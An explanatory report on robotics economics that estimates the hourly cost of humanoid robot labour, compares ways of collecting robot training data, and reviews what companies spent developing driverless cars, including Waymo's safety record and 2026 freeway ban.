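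*Humanoid Robots' Production Costs to Drop 70% Over Next Decade, Report Says* (Qian, 2025) covers a forecast by Bain, another consulting firm, that the parts for a humanoid will fall from $40,000 to $50,000 today to between $10,000 and $20,000 by 2035. Bain expects the biggest price falls, of 70 to 80%, in force sensors and in roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Those two make up about 40% of the cost, so they would lower the total by only about 30%. To reach the forecast, the other parts would also have to fall in price by roughly half or more. That may well happen, and Unitree already builds a small humanoid for less than Bain's 2035 figure.

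### The cost of an hour's work

Ord's measure for software agents, the cost of replacing an hour of human work, suits robots too. A simple formula for a robot's cost per human-equivalent hour is

cost = [(P/L + mP)/H + w/n + e] / s.

P is the robot's price and L its life in years, so the purchase costs P/L a year. Maintenance costs mP a year, where m is a share of the price. Dividing their sum by H, the hours the robot works in a year, gives the machine's cost per hour. A supervisor earns w an hour and looks after n robots, so supervision costs w/n an hour for each robot. Energy costs e an hour. The robot's speed relative to a person, counting only successful work, is s. A robot that works at half a person's pace and fails one time in five has an s of 0.4.

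A $30,000 robot that lasts three years and needs maintenance worth 10% of its price each year would cost $13,000 a year to buy and maintain. Its supervisor would earn $25 an hour, and its energy would cost $0.20 an hour.

In the expensive case, the robot works one shift, or 2,000 hours a year, at a third of a person's speed, and each supervisor looks after five robots. The machine costs $6.50 an hour, supervision $5 and energy $0.20, for a total of $11.70 an hour. The robot needs three hours to do what a person does in one, so it costs about $35 to replace an hour of human work.

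In the cheap case, the same robot at the same price works 6,000 hours a year as fast as a person, and one supervisor looks after 50 robots. The machine then costs $2.17 an hour and supervision $0.50, so the total with energy is about $3 an hour.

Changing one input of the expensive case at a time shows which matter most:

| Change to the expensive case | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|
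| No change | $35.10 |
| Energy is free | $34.50 |
| The robot costs $15,000 | $25.35 |
| It works 6,000 hours a year | $22.10 |
| One supervisor looks after 50 robots | $21.60 |
| It works as fast as a person | $11.70 |

Speed matters most because the cost per human-equivalent hour is the total hourly cost, including the supervisor's wage, divided by the robot's speed. Tripling the hours the robot works reduces only the machine's share of that cost. In the expensive case, even if the robot were free, it would cost $15.60 per human-equivalent hour to run because it would still be slow and need watching. In the cheap case, the machine makes up about three quarters of the cost. Cheaper hardware therefore helps most after better software has made the robot fast and independent.

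The two answers are close to the $2 and $35 in the title of the Fortune commentary by Chaddha and Minevich. Neither is a neutral observer, since Chaddha runs Mayfield, a venture capital firm that backs technology start-ups, and Minevich invests in AI and advises companies on it. Their article recommends that robot makers sell work by results instead of selling machines, but it clearly states where its figures come from. The $2 is an estimate by the consultancy Roland Berger that covers energy, software, network and scheduled maintenance, but not the purchase. Leaving the purchase out of the cheap case above would lower it from $2.87 to $1.20. JPMorgan's estimate is $10 to $12, and the figure of more than $35 comes from reports on early industrial deployments, where robots may stand idle for much of the day and need close supervision.

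Chaddha and Minevich conclude that a robot's schedule matters more than its price. The formula gives the same result when the extra hours are as large as in these cases, but speed matters more than either. Their discussion of Digit illustrates this. Agility's figure of $400,000 over five years comes to $40 an hour on one shift and $20 on two. Agility estimates that a worker costs $30 an hour, so Digit becomes cheaper at about 2,700 hours a year. That comparison assumes a Digit is as productive as a person and leaves out the cost of supervision. Chaddha and Minevich also cite a JPMorgan estimate that matching one worker currently takes about two humanoids. If that applied to Digit, s would be 0.5 and the robot would have to work about 5,300 hours a year to break even, which is more than two and a half shifts.

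A customer who rents a robot faces a similar problem. Sankar, whose firm Dynamo invests in start-ups, calculates that rent of $8,500 a month comes to about $49 an hour if the robot works a single shift. He puts the full cost of a warehouse worker at $24 to $28 an hour, a little below Agility's figure, so the robot needs to work about two shifts to match it. Agility can make a robot that can work 20 hours a day, but a warehouse without enough work for a second shift would still pay more for the robot than for a worker.

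Some robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person steers them the whole time. Then n is 1, and the cost of running the robot includes the operator's entire wage. Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that a fully teleoperated G1 can still move bins for less than $30 an hour. They assume a two-year life, two shifts a day and a service contract that costs 15% of the purchase price each year. At their price of $27,300, the machine itself costs only about $4.40 an hour, so most of the total must be the operator's pay. Unless the robot works faster than a person, teleoperation can save money only if the operator earns less than the worker the robot replaces, perhaps by working from a poorer country.

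The robot's lifespan may be the least certain input. Knuhtsen and colleagues assume two years for a G1, and Agility assumes five for a Digit. Few humanoids have worked long enough to test these assumptions. Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its equipment in 2025, which Sankar interprets as older robots leaving service early, though the filing does not identify the equipment. The formula also treats L as independent of H, although joints wear out with use. If the $30,000 robot lasted only 6,000 working hours, running it for three shifts would wear it out in a year, and the cheap case would cost about $6 an hour instead of $3.

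## Why is robot training data expensive, and can it be made cheap?

In the expensive case above, the cost of an hour's work would fall from $35 to about $7 if software made the robot as fast as a person and let one supervisor watch fifty robots. Most developers now hope to get that software by training models on examples, which they usually have to produce themselves, one movement at a time.

### What a training example contains

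*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) describes the usual method. A person steers a robot through a task, such as folding a shirt, while a computer records the robot's state and the pictures from its cameras. Each training example comes from one moment of the recording. The model receives the pictures and the robot's state and predicts what the robot will do next, for instance as a set of joint angles. Training brings these predictions closer to what the robot did.

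*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, recommends recording both the command sent to a robot and the movement that followed, because the two can differ, as when a gripper stalls against a box. The record should also describe the robot and its control system, since the same numbers can produce different movements on different machines. Unlike a sentence, which means the same on any computer, a list of joint angles is of little use to a robot with different joints.

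A training example for a language model is a piece of text with the next part hidden, and people had already written the text for their own reasons. Potter cites an estimate by Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text existed in 2024. Nobody had a similar reason to record the joint angles of a machine folding a shirt. Such data does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026, *Teach and Grow*). There was plenty of video of people folding shirts, but video doesn't record motor commands or how hard anyone pulled.

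### The 100,000-year gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything used to train a large model of text and images. The largest set of teleoperated robot recordings reported by then contained about one year of data. Many robots and operators had collected it in slightly less than a year, so at that rate, collecting as much robot data as ChatGPT was trained on would take about 100,000 years.

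Both figures are plausible as orders of magnitude. The largest language models learn from tens of trillions of tokens, and a person reading 300 tokens a minute without sleeping would need 95,000 years to read 15 trillion. For robots, *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists one company's private collection at more than 10,000 hours, which is a little over a year of data.

Inferring a date from the data gap is much weaker, and Goldberg meant it as a warning about current methods rather than a forecast. The inference assumes that collection never speeds up. If the stock of recordings doubled every year, it would reach 100,000 years of data in about 17 years. The inference also counts only recordings of robots that people steer, and developers now use several other kinds of data.

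The most doubtful assumption is that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a person would need to read the internet. Nobody knows how much text is equivalent to an hour of folding clothes. Robots might need far fewer hours, since existing models can already recognise a shirt and describe roughly what people do with one. They might also need more than expected. Nie and colleagues point out that an object's position, the camera angle, the clutter and the material interact, so a robot that has encountered each of them separately may still fail when they occur together.

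### What an hour of teleoperation costs

Teleoperation produces the data that most closely matches the robot that will use it. According to Ma and colleagues, it requires a robot, a set of controls, a trained operator throughout, a prepared scene and continual maintenance. Even ALOHA, a two-armed platform designed to be cheap, costs about $20,000 per station.

The formula for a robot's hourly cost needs only small changes here. Each robot has its own operator, who earns the full wage w, and u is the share of recorded time that is good enough to train on:

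cost per usable hour = [(P/L + mP)/H + w] / u.

Suppose a station lasts three years, runs for 2,000 hours a year and costs 10% of its price each year to maintain, and its operator costs $25 an hour. In the second column of figures, a $200,000 industrial humanoid replaces the station.

| Share of recordings that are usable | $20,000 station | $200,000 humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| All | $29 | $68 |
| Half | $59 | $137 |
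| A quarter | $117 | $273 |

The cost of robot training data depends heavily on how much of it is usable, and there is no standard figure for that share. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are useful. Operators often cannot feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy. The difficulty also depends on the robot's hand. In tests in *ImMimic* (2025), operators controlling either of two multi-fingered hands succeeded in at most 30% of attempts to use a hammer. Success rates were higher with simple grippers.

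With the cheap station, the operator accounts for $25 of the $29, so a cheaper robot would save very little. The formula also leaves out the cost of moving to new places. For the DROID dataset, 50 people took 12 months to record 350 hours in 564 scenes, or seven hours per person. They presumably had other work, but moving a robot to a new place and setting it up also takes time, and nobody records during it.

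At $59 an hour, 100,000 years of usable recordings would cost about $51 billion, roughly five times what Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. Recording them would also take 88,000 stations and their operators ten years, and nobody has come close to organising that. But data is a fixed cost, so teleoperation on this scale would be extremely expensive for the first company to try it without necessarily making each robot expensive. The data would cost about $5,100 per robot if ten million were built, much less than the price of most humanoid bodies.

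### Making demonstrations in simulation

A simulated robot needs no repairs, and a computer can run many copies of it at once. Goldberg thinks simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips. It is much less reliable for handling objects, where the result depends on tiny changes in contact, friction and the way materials bend. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Somebody also has to design the simulated rooms, which contain only the kinds of mess the designer thought of.

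Within those limits, simulated data has become very cheap. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, built a system that automates most of its production. An AI agent receives a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and videos of the objects. It uses software tools to rebuild the objects in a simulator and divides the task into stages: line the gripper up with the handle, reach it, and pull along the drawer's axis. Each stage has a test for whether the robot has completed it.

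A controller that calculates its movements step by step then tries this program. A separate check tests whether the drawer opened, and if it didn't, the agent repairs the program. Of 45 programs, 29 passed on the first try and another 14 passed after repairs. Successful runs become training examples for a faster controller, which improves by trial and error and then produces demonstrations in bulk.

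In an hour of production, the automatic system made 247 minutes of successful demonstrations, while a person steering a simulated robot made 23. Preparing the system's controller cost an average of $6.95 per task, so using a person was cheaper at first. The two methods' total costs became equal after an average of 35 successful demonstrations, ranging from 16 to 57 depending on the task.

This comparison is biased against the system in one way and towards it in others. The researchers priced human labour at the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. At $25 an hour, the system would break even after about ten demonstrations. But they did not count the cost of preparing the simulated scenes, and the people in the comparison were not using a real robot. Real recordings cost more and may also be worth more, since they include the effects of real friction.

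The demonstrations were useful for training. Wang and colleagues trained a model using camera data from 500 demonstrations per task, and it succeeded 46% of the time in simulation, compared with 22% for the best rival method. Results varied widely by task. The model pushed an emergency-stop button 96% of the time, but stacked three cubes only 13% of the time and almost never stood a bottle upright. The best single model trained on all nine tasks succeeded only 21% of the time. Models trained for six tasks transferred to two types of real robot arm with no further training. However, all nine tasks used hard objects such as cubes, cups and drawers, which are easier to simulate than cloth and food.

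### Recording people with grippers in their hands

Another way to save money is to record demonstrations without a robot. With the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), a person does the task using a handheld gripper with a camera attached, and software works out the gripper's path from the camera and motion sensors. *Physical AI* lists one UMI collection with 1,400 demonstrations of arranging a cup, recorded in 30 places. The recordings contain no data on robot joints or motor commands, so engineers have to check that a robot's arm can follow the same path and allow for delays in its response.

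In the example above, leaving out the robot saves only about $4 an hour, because the person still needs to be paid. The larger savings come from the person working at a natural speed, spoiling fewer recordings and recording in places where a robot would get in the way.

The robotics company Generalist has used this approach on a large scale. Its "data hands" are wearable pincers that record small movements and images, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. By April 2026, the company had more than half a million hours of recordings. If it paid people $25 an hour to make them, the wages came to about $12.5 million, which is not much by the standards of frontier AI.

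Generalist used these recordings to train GEN-1, a robot foundation model, meaning a model that learns from broad data before developers adapt it to particular robots and tasks. This pretraining included no robot data at all. For each task the company then added about an hour of robot data, which had to teach the model both the task and how to move that robot's body. Generalist published success rates for three tasks:

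| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0, November 2025 | GEN-1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The first two columns are better evidence of the effect of data, because they compare the same kind of model with and without pretraining. On average, pretraining raised success from 19% to 64%. GEN-1 had more data, more compute and better training methods, so its further improvement cannot all be due to data. In longer runs, GEN-1 folded 86 T-shirts in a row without help. It could also fold a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for earlier models.

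These are Generalist's own results on tasks it chose to show. The company says that some other tasks it tried did not reach 99%, and that some jobs need even higher reliability. But if an hour of robot data is enough for a new task, collecting it by teleoperation would cost about $59 to $117 at the rates above, which would deter hardly anyone with a useful task in mind.

### Recording people with cameras on their heads

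People can also wear a camera while they work with their bare hands. Researchers call the result egocentric video because it shows the task from the worker's point of view. In *EgoMimic*, Kareer, Patel and colleagues (2024) used glasses that weigh 75 grams and track the wearer's hands in three dimensions. They mounted an identical pair on a two-armed robot, so the human and robot video came from the same kind of camera.

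Hands and robot arms still look and move differently. The researchers blacked out both in the pictures and drew a red line over each to show its direction. They adjusted the two sets of movements to a common scale and converted the hand's path to a fixed point of view, since a person's head moves while they work. They then trained one model on both kinds of recording. It scored 34% to 228% better than models trained on robot data alone, depending on the task.

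Most of the saving comes from speed. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which an hour yielded 1,400 demonstrations by hand and 135 by teleoperation. The task must have been very short, since each demonstration took about 2.6 seconds by hand and 27 by teleoperation. If labour costs $25 an hour, a demonstration costs about two cents by hand and 22 cents with the $20,000 station. The robot also scored higher with the cheaper data, reaching 128 points when the extra hour of data came from hands and 74 when it came from a robot.

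*HumanEgo* (2026) varied the mix of robot data and human video while holding the total at 30 minutes of recordings. With robot data alone, its model succeeded 65% of the time. Replacing a quarter of the robot data with human video raised this to 72.5%, replacing three quarters raised it to 90%, and using only human video raised it to 95%. The researchers attribute the improvement to smoother movements, less waiting and a wider range of positions. They advise against collecting any teleoperation data for their system. This is surprising, since Kareer and colleagues used both kinds of data, and results from half an hour of recordings may be a poor guide to training on thousands of hours.

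Ma and colleagues made a much larger comparison. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric video and another of the same type on 5,000 hours of recordings from various robots. Both models then learned from the same 1,500 robot demonstrations, 100 for each of 15 tasks. The researchers measured each model's loss, meaning how far its predicted movements were from the real ones in recordings it had not seen.

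| Pretraining data, 5,000 hours | Loss on the 15 learned tasks | Loss on 25 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| Egocentric video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

The data source made little difference on tasks the models had learned, but on new tasks video gave a loss about 20% lower than robot recordings did. The loss with robot recordings stayed near 0.025 whether the researchers used 100 hours or 5,000. With video, the loss kept falling, but by roughly the same amount each time the hours grew by the same factor, so the next equal improvement would need about 50 times as much video.

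The paper's most impressive figures come from a different comparison, between a model pretrained on video and one with no pretraining on data from either people or robots. On a real robot, the model pretrained on video succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the other model. These tests show that pretraining on video is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than pretraining on robot data when a real robot does the task.

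The video model's lower loss has several possible explanations. In the 100-hour sets, the video contained about 45,000 separate movements and the robot recordings about 8,000, so matching by hours gave the video model many more examples. The robot recordings also excluded the test tasks, whereas a large collection of everyday video may well include people doing similar things. A developer who only wants a cheap robot may not care which explanation is right, because an hour of video costs less than an hour of robot recordings and seems at least as useful for training.

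Preparing video for training still costs money. The steps Ma and colleagues list are filtering, removing duplicates, checking for private material and estimating the hand's movements. They expect computers to do most of this work once for each recording, which costs far less than paying an operator by the hour.

### Volunteers and working robots

Some owners of cheap robots share their recordings for free. The best-known group is LeRobot, whose members use an inexpensive arm called the SO-100, and their recordings were enough to pretrain a small model called SmolVLA. Open arms like this cost less than $1,000 (Felix and Yanase, 2026, *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume*). Volunteers record in settings that a company would not think of, but their skill varies, and models trained on demonstrations of mixed quality do markedly worse than models trained only on skilled operators' demonstrations.

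Felix and Yanase add that LeRobot's recordings concentrate on what researchers like to study. They propose a larger community of people building practical applications, all with the same low-cost robot. They are developing that robot themselves, and their proposal is a hypothesis with no results yet.

Robots can also collect data without anyone steering them. In a project called AutoRT, one model described the scene, another suggested tasks, and the system sent each task to a robot's existing software or to a human operator. This saves on operators, but someone still has to put the objects back after every attempt, and a person or program has to judge whether the attempt succeeded. A robot working alone may also keep repeating a task it can already do. *Physical AI* cites a study in which the costs of resetting objects and judging attempts remained large, and a few human demonstrations sometimes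 helped more than many attempts by the robot alone.

Practice is more useful for improving a skill a robot already has. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, reported in March 2026 that a few hours of practice data made its models faster at precise tasks.

Goldberg prefers to collect data from robots doing paid work. He co-founded Ambi Robotics and says its parcel-sorting robots gathered 22 years of data in four years while handling more than 100 million packages. That is about 190,000 hours, several times more than all the public teleoperation data that Ma and colleagues could find. Customers pay for the robots, so recording the data adds little cost.

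Working robots record data only on tasks they can already do, which is a weakness of this plan. Goldberg accepts this and suggests starting with a single task in which the objects vary, then expanding to related skills. Ambi, for example, has expanded from sorting parcels to stacking them. Getting to cooking dinner would take many more such steps, and Goldberg does not say how many or who would pay for each.

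### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

Hands use information that a camera does not capture. Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025) that companies training humanoids on video are collecting the wrong data. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip, and others respond to pressure or stretching of the skin.

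Brooks describes an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After the researchers anaesthetised her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped matches, and took about four times as long, even though she could still see and had used her hands all her life.

Brooks's more fundamental argument is that earlier AI succeeded with signals that people already knew how to capture, store and play back to someone else. Speech recognition used methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep the parts of a voice that a listener needs. Image recognition relied on cameras, and language models relied on writing. Touch has no such tradition, so Brooks doubts that anyone knows what to record. He estimates that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

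Brooks has a commercial interest here, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why they should not wait for humanoids. His interest does not affect the argument about touch, but there are several replies to that argument.

A person who wears pincers or uses bare hands can still feel the object, and so moves correctly. The recording captures these movements but not the touch that guided them. This helps with an ordinary jar lid, but less with an unusually stiff one, because the person pushes harder while the movement looks mostly the same on camera.

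Many jobs may also need less touch than lighting a match. Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, observes that towels and T-shirts are forgiving, because a robot can see whether it has hold of the cloth and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. GEN-1's success with T-shirts is therefore weak evidence against Brooks. Its success at putting phones into cases is harder for him to explain, because a case fits tightly. But Generalist trained GEN-1 specifically for that task, and Brooks claims that skills learned this way will not transfer to everything else a hand can do. Holson's own test for humanoids includes hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

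Researchers can also add touch to the recordings. *Physical AI* describes FreeTacMan, a portable system that records touch and vision together. Brooks praises an MIT project in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached, and sensors on the robot's fingers record contact. Such sensors are still crude. A wrist sensor measures the total force but not how it spreads across the fingertips. A well-known fingertip sensor takes 60 pictures a second, so it can miss a brief slip. Touch sensors would also make recordings more expensive, and existing hours of ordinary video contain no touch data.

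If touch remains missing, robots may be slow rather than useless. The woman with numb fingers still lit the match, but a robot that fumbled as she did would cost four times as much for the same work.

### Hands, grippers and variety

Even a perfect recording of a human hand doesn't directly show how a robot should move, because most robots have two-pronged grippers. Software has to convert the movement of five fingers into a gripper position and a degree of opening, and the robot's arm may not be able to reach that position. *Physical AI* therefore warns against treating estimated hand movements as robot commands.

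The usual remedy is to add a small amount of robot data at the end, as in the experiments by Generalist and by Ma and colleagues. In *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) also changed the earlier stage, when the model trains on human video. They showed their model one person doing a task and made it predict the movements of another person doing the same task somewhere else. The model could not succeed by copying the background, which favored learning about the hand and the object. With this change, the model's success rate on a set of test tasks, measured after training on robot data, rose from 40.9% to 68.3%, and a stronger model's rose from 59.8% to 77.7%.

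Wearable pincers avoid much of the mismatch because the person uses a tool like the robot's own. However, people can't use them to record tasks that require fingers.

Another objection to Goldberg's count of hours is that the variety of the data matters more than the amount. Amirian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which robots coped better with new surroundings as the number of places and objects in their training grew, while more demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. This fits the flat line that Ma and colleagues found for robot recordings, most of which come from a limited set of laboratories. If the objection is right, a thousand hours of data from one data factory may help less than ten hours from each of fifty homes.

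This is a further disadvantage for teleoperation, because every new place means moving a robot. A person with a phone strapped to their head can record in another place at almost no extra cost. Amirian and colleagues used this method to collect 10,124 hours from 12,227 people in about 15,500 settings, mostly workplaces, including a watchmaker's bench. The typical contributor recorded about 21 minutes. The researchers work for the company that made the dataset and have not yet trained a robot on it. They have shown that variety is cheap to collect, but the evidence that it helps comes from other people's experiments.

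The number of hours recorded still matters. In Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, more pretraining data led to higher success on real robots, though the best results also needed plenty of recordings of the particular task. Felix and Yanase suggest that variety determines which situations a robot has seen, and volume makes it reliable in them. If so, a robot that has seen every kind of kitchen only once may still be unreliable in a kitchen.

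### New homes and new tasks

The gains from cheap data hold fairly well for new objects, less certainly for new places, and have hardly been shown for entirely new tasks. The clearest result for objects comes from Ma and colleagues, who report a 90% success rate on three tasks, including placing a cup on a coaster.

Kareer and colleagues found that their robot could work in scenes that appeared only in the human recordings. This is useful because somebody could walk through a customer's kitchen with camera glasses before the robot arrives, but a person still has to go there first. Generalist's GEN-0 gives some indirect support for transfer between places, since different people collected its pretraining data and its task data in entirely different environments. Each robot still had recordings of the task it was going to do.

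The evidence is thinner for new tasks. Ma and colleagues found that video lowered the loss on the 25 tasks their models had not learned, meaning that the predicted movements were closer to the recorded ones, but they did not have a robot carry out those tasks. Park and colleagues found their largest gains at the unfamiliar levels of their test. Physical Intelligence describes its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, as a "step-change in generalization", while Felix and Yanase say that the leading companies' models still need new demonstrations for each new task.

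A factory has a few tasks that hardly change, so an hour of recordings for each would cost very little. In a home, the owner may ask for a task that nobody has recorded, in a room that nobody has filmed, and will not want to spend an hour steering the robot through it first.

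## What did it cost to develop driverless cars?

Driverless cars are robots that don't need hands, so their makers don't have to solve the problem of touch. But they move fast around people, and a mistake can kill someone. Companies have probably spent more time and money on them than on any other robot that relies on learned AI. General Motors (GM) spent more than $10 billion trying to develop them, then gave up. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs more than 4,000 driverless cars.

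### Three companies' spending

Waymo began in 2009 as a project inside Google. GM bought the start-up Cruise in 2016. Argo AI followed in 2017 with a $1 billion investment and backing from Ford and Volkswagen, according to Covering Companies, a journalism site at the City University of New York. All three planned to run driverless taxis, or robotaxis.

| Who | Sum | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
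| Argo AI | $2.7 billion, October 2022 | Fall in the value of Ford's stake |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion, 2016–2024 | GM's investment |
| Waymo | $21 billion, February and October 2026 | New investment and a loan, partly still unspent |
| Whole industry | More than $100 billion by October 2022 | Estimate quoted by Ford's chief executive |

Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in October 2022. Lienert and White (2022) reported that a $2.7 billion charge pushed Ford to a quarterly loss of $827 million. The charge is an accounting figure and doesn't show how much cash Ford had spent. AP's *Ford disbands Argo AI autonomous vehicle unit, posts loss* (2022) describes how Ford's executives saw no path to a profit from fully driverless cars and moved the money to systems that help a human driver. Doug Field, who led Ford's technology development, called a city robotaxi "harder than putting a man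 on the moon" (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*).

In 2022, GM was increasing its investment in Cruise. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco. Cruise halted its service and recalled its cars, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the crash. GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited long development times, high costs and growing competition (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told analysts that deploying and growing the business would take "quite a bit of capital" and that it was not GM's core business (RetailWire, 2024, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*).

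Both carmakers still had money, but each decided that the remaining cost was too high for the sales it expected. Money already spent should not affect that decision, since a company cannot get it back by carrying on.

Waymo's spending is harder to establish because Alphabet reports it combined with several smaller businesses in a division called Other Bets. *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, up from a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier. Not all of that loss is Waymo's. The division's loss was about 5% of Alphabet's operating income for the quarter, so Alphabet can afford to wait much longer than most owners could.

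Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) reports that Alphabet was expected to supply $13 billion. In October Waymo took on its first debt, borrowing $5 billion. *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (Dina, 2026) puts the interest rate at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark. That margin reflects a considerable risk to the lenders.

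### What the money paid for

Waymo's cars account for little of the cost. If all 4,488 cost $200,000 each, a high estimate, the fleet would cost about $900 million, less than half of what Other Bets lost in one quarter. Alphabet doesn't publish a breakdown of the rest, but the main items and their likely sizes are fairly clear.

Engineers are a large fixed cost. For illustration, 2,500 engineers costing $400,000 each per year would cost $1 billion a year. Test driving also requires paying a person to sit at the wheel and take over when the car makes a mistake. At $25 an hour and an average of 25 miles an hour, the wages come to $1 a mile. In simulation, engineers can replay a near miss thousands of times with small changes, which takes compute but no car or driver. Like simulated kitchens, these simulations can only test situations that somebody recorded or thought of.

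Other costs recur with each new city. Waymo makes a detailed map before it opens a service and then has to keep it up to date. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes an expansion process that includes trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads.

The cost of remote assistance grows with the fleet. When a car's software may not handle a situation correctly, the car can contact a person in an office, who gives advice but usually doesn't steer. If that person earns $25 an hour and looks after 20 cars, the assistance costs $1.25 per car for each hour of driving. A safety driver in every car would cost $25 per car each hour at the same wage, so most of the saving from a driverless car depends on how rarely it needs help.

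### Why safety is expensive to prove

Test driving and simulation also have to show that the car is safe, and this takes far more miles than teaching it to drive. Suppose a car has dangerous failures at a rate of p per mile, and that they happen independently. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need this chance to be 5% or less. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn has to be about 3, so they need

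n ≈ 3/p

miles without a failure.

Road crashes in the United States kill slightly more than one person for every 100 million miles driven. If that rate is rounded to one, a company would need to drive 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars do better. A hundred test cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take almost 14 years to drive that far. Alphabet could easily pay the drivers' wages, which would come to $300 million, but few companies would want to wait that long.

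That figure assumes no deaths; after one death, the company would need about 470 million miles. If its cars were only 20% safer than human drivers, it would need nearly seven billion miles to have an even chance of proving it. Miles driven before a major software change are weaker evidence, because they come from a system no longer on the road.

Companies therefore measure more common events. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, 3/p is about 740,000 miles, so a fleet can collect useful evidence about ordinary crashes quite quickly. However, Hughes (2026) warns in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*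 that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers, which complicates the comparison.

Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, reports on Waymo's own analysis, which covers more miles. Over 271 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo puts the reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,025. The difference was larger for pedestrians and cyclists. Lower crash rates than those of human drivers have thus been found in two analyses, one from outside the company. But 271 million miles is still too few to compare deaths, which would require 300 million miles even with a perfect record.

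### Waymo's service and the freeway ban

After a long wait, Waymo's service grew quickly. The company reports in *Accelerating our global growth* (2026) that it gave 15 million rides in 2025, more than three times as many as in 2024. By February 2026 it was giving over 400,000 rides a week with about 2,500 cars, so each car averaged roughly 23 rides a day. By November it had 4,488 cars and operated in 15 US cities. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

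On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Three of them had driven into a construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco, and another had tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where its cars had driven on them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

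Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. They covered every car in the fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane fault but was still working on a remedy, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

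Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars in June for driving into freeway construction zones. Its cars have also failed to stop for school buses with flashing red lights, and Waymo said it had finished updating its software to fix this by 17 November 2025. A year later the federal safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents reported to it had happened after the update was finished (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo also paused service in five cities after a software patch failed to keep its cars out of standing water.

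Waymo can have a good crash record despite these faults, because a car that enters a closed lane and hits nobody adds nothing to the crash statistics, even though it could have killed a road worker. When one taxi driver ignores a police officer, other drivers can keep working, but Waymo's cars all run much the same software, so a few incidents can take the whole fleet off the freeway. Sending a correction to 4,488 cars costs very little, but Waymo first has to find one and show that it works.

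### More sensors or cheaper cars

Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distances with pulses of laser light. If glare blinds a camera, another kind of sensor may still detect a pedestrian. Tesla relies on cameras, which are cheaper, and expects software to compensate for the lack of radar and lidar.

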